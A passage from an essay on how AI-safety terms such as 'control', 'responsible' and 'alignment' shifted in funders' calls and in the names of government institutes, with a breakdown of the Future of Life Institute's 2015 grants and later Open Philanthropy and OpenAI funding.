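Anthropic's phrase comes from a legal document that Willison (2026) quotes in a separate post. "Responsibly" appeared in the official purposes of both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2021, when "responsible AI" was a fashionable label. But the adverb is very vague and commits neither company to fairness, privacy or anything else on the usual lists of responsible AI principles.

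None of these phrases contains "control". The word had named a research problem, and organisations describing their purpose mostly preferred to mention the benefits.

### Two government institutes change their names

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute's original plans had covered harms to society as well as dangerous capabilities and loss of control, so its remit narrowed.

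After "security" entered its name, the British institute continued to work on controlling advanced AI as well as on threats from hackers and terrorists. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on alignment and control.

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It kept its voluntary testing agreements with companies and continued to study whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Its new tasks included looking for back doors and covert influence in foreign AI systems, and resisting foreign regulation that the US government considered burdensome.

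A few months before the renaming, the institute's parent agency had sent its research partners a revised agreement that no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness". Researchers had spent years arguing about how safety differs from ethics, but the officials who revised the agreement apparently saw the terms as one political package. Their grouping is perhaps the nearest thing in the record to a catch-all, though they created it by rejecting terms they disliked. "Control" was not among the removed terms, and the AI Action Plan used it approvingly that July.

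### The 2015 open letter and the grants

In January 2015 Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and dozens of AI specialists signed an open letter in which they asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The Future of Life Institute had drafted the letter and circulated it at a conference in Puerto Rico. More than 8,600 people eventually signed. A longer accompanying document mentioned the "control problem" in roughly Bostrom's sense, as something researchers still had to solve for superintelligence.

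Musk gave $10 million for the research. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2015) announced that most of the money would go to technical work on AI and the rest to related work in economics, law, ethics and policy. The call for proposals followed a week later.

The call for proposals, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), lists "control" as one of four topics in computer science. For a program that plans deliveries, verification means proving that the program meets its specification. Validity means making sure that a program that meets its specification doesn't also do things nobody wanted, such as sending vans through a playground. Security means keeping intruders from tampering with the program. Control means keeping "meaningful human control" of it once it is running.

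This splits Bostrom's problem in two. Giving a machine the right goals falls mostly under validity, and only what people can do afterwards falls under control. The institute described control with the phrase that Article 36 had made popular in the debate about weapons. It also invited work on liability, privacy, autonomous weapons and unemployment. The call therefore covered a broad range of topics within months of *Superintelligence*, but its term for that range was "robust and beneficial", and "control" covered one small part of it.

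The Future of Life Institute chose 37 proposals from nearly 300. Its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives the total funding as $7.1 million, but the grants listed there add up to $6.7 million. The table sorts the projects by the main problem in each project's title and summary. The summaries come from the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

| Main problem | Grants | Amount | Example |
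|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, including superintelligence | 12 | $2,587,000 | Designing an agent that lets its programmers correct its goals |
| Learning what people want | 4 | $690,000 | Inferring preferences from people who procrastinate |
| Building ethics into machines | 3 | $675,000 | Making a planning program avoid harmful side effects |
| Reliability of ordinary systems | 9 | $1,560,000 | Predicting when an image recognition network will be wrong |
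| Law, weapons, the economy and research ethics | 8 | $1,104,000 | Deciding who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm |
| Teaching | 1 | $88,000 | A summer programme for gifted school students |

Some projects could go in more than one row. Adrian Weller, for example, proposed AI agents that would police other agents and perhaps set traps for them, which might be useful for ordinary software as well as for superintelligence. But his grant was only $50,000, so moving it would hardly change the totals.

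Advanced AI looks like the clear winner, with 39% of the money. More than half of that, however, was a single grant of $1.5 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre under Bostrom. Without it, advanced AI received about 21% of what was left, less than the reliability of ordinary systems. Bostrom's proposal was also about policy. Its aim was to work out what governments and companies should do before superintelligence arrived, including about "irresponsible governments". The largest grant to the best-known student of the control problem was therefore mainly for the task he listed separately as AI governance. (Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes the centre's research as both technical and policy work.)

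Judging by the titles and summaries, none of the 37 projects was about discrimination, the subject that critics of superintelligence research most often say it neglects. The term "beneficial" was broad enough to include work on drones, stock markets and unemployment.

Only two of the grants have "control" in their titles. Heather Roff's was about meaningful human control of weapons, and Wendell Wallach's was for a series of workshops on "Control and Responsible Innovation" in autonomous machines. Neither was specifically about superintelligence. Paul Christiano's grant for "Counterfactual Human Oversight" doesn't have the word in its title, but it also supported his blog, "AI Control". He wanted to study systems that do what their operator would have done if she had been involved in the decision. Such a system could act much faster than one that stops to ask her. But it would be dangerous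 if it predicted her wrongly, and she might not understand a complicated field well enough to judge decisions in it.

The new grants were large by the standards of 2015. If spread over three years, they came to about $2.2 million a year. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, put the annual budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's institute at about $1 million each.

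Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had added $1,186,000 to Musk's money. In a later review, it reported that the programme had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees organised or attended. It thought the grants had made safety research seem more legitimate and had led researchers in neighbouring fields to consider it, but was unsure of the size of these effects. The number of papers can't show how large they were, because a professor with a grant for software verification would probably have written papers on the subject anyway.

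### Did the wording steer the money?

The Future of Life Institute's second round of grants is the best candidate for a call whose wording changed before the grants did. In 2018 the institute asked only for work on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and it gave about $2 million to ten teams. None of them was an obvious successor to the economists and weapons specialists funded in 2015. We would expect the wording to change first if it influences what gets funded.

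But in July 2015 the institute had already said it would spend the remaining $4 million on whichever areas looked most promising. The institute decided to specialise first, then put that decision into effect with the new call. If it had kept the old wording and told its reviewers to prefer work on AGI, the grants might have been much the same, though many applicants would have wasted their time.

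The Future of Life Institute later changed how it described the purpose of its first round of grants. Its *Grants Timeline* (2015) gives August 2018 as the end of the longest ones. In 2015 their stated purpose was to keep AI "robust and beneficial". On a later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, the purpose of the same 37 grants is to keep AI "safe, ethical and beneficial". A reader who saw only the later page might think the institute had set out to fund AI ethics in the sense of fairness and accountability, but the ethics projects were mostly about teaching machines to make moral judgements.

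Open Philanthropy's aims also stayed fairly steady while the terms it used changed. It gave about $5.5 million to help start Russell's centre in 2016, and according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* it had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022. In a 2021 call for proposals it defined alignment as the problem of creating AI systems that are more capable than their designers and robustly try to do what the designers intended. This definition combines Bostrom's focus on powerful machines with Christiano's emphasis on what a system tries to do. In February 2025 it offered about $40 million for "technical AI safety research" in 21 areas, including research on controlling models that might be misaligned. That November it changed its name to Coefficient Giving and renamed its programme on the risks of advanced AI "Navigating Transformative AI".

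Throughout, the funder mainly paid people to prevent catastrophes from very capable AI. The methods changed more than the aim did. MIRI had worked on the mathematics of idealised agents, but the 2021 call was for projects that used deep learning systems. By 2025 most of the work was on language models. Advances in AI explain that shift better than any change of label.

The US National Science Foundation funded research on fairness and on safety under separate names, with a different private partner for each. In 2019 the foundation and Amazon announced a $20 million programme on fairness in AI. In 2023 the foundation and Open Philanthropy offered another $20 million for "safe learning-enabled systems", meaning programs that learn from data and that people can confidently show to be safe. The separate calls suggest that a broad term was not drawing money from one subject to the other, since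 one would then expect a single fund with a vague title.

OpenAI may soon provide a better test. In October 2025 its foundation promised $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", and in *Our principles* Altman promised to make "significant use" of the foundation's resources for resilience. His examples are defences against new pathogens of any type and using AI to secure open-source software. These would protect society from what people do with AI, but would help much less against a model that its developers can't control. Altman says resilience isn't OpenAI's only safety strategy. If money for alignment shrinks as money for resilience grows, the word "resilience" will at least have come before the change in funding.

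Wording had a more visible effect on how applicants described their work. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute gave priority to research on AI far beyond current abilities, but also accepted work on present systems that might be a first step. Michael Wooldridge proposed a code of ethics for AI researchers, based on medicine, driverless cars and automated trading. His abstract adds that the project will "also explore" whether such codes could reduce the risks of future research into superintelligence. He may well have been interested in that question for years, but a sensible applicant would also add such a sentence after reading the call, and it needn't have changed most of his daily work. Finding out whether such sentences won anyone a grant would require the 260 or so proposals that the institute turned down.
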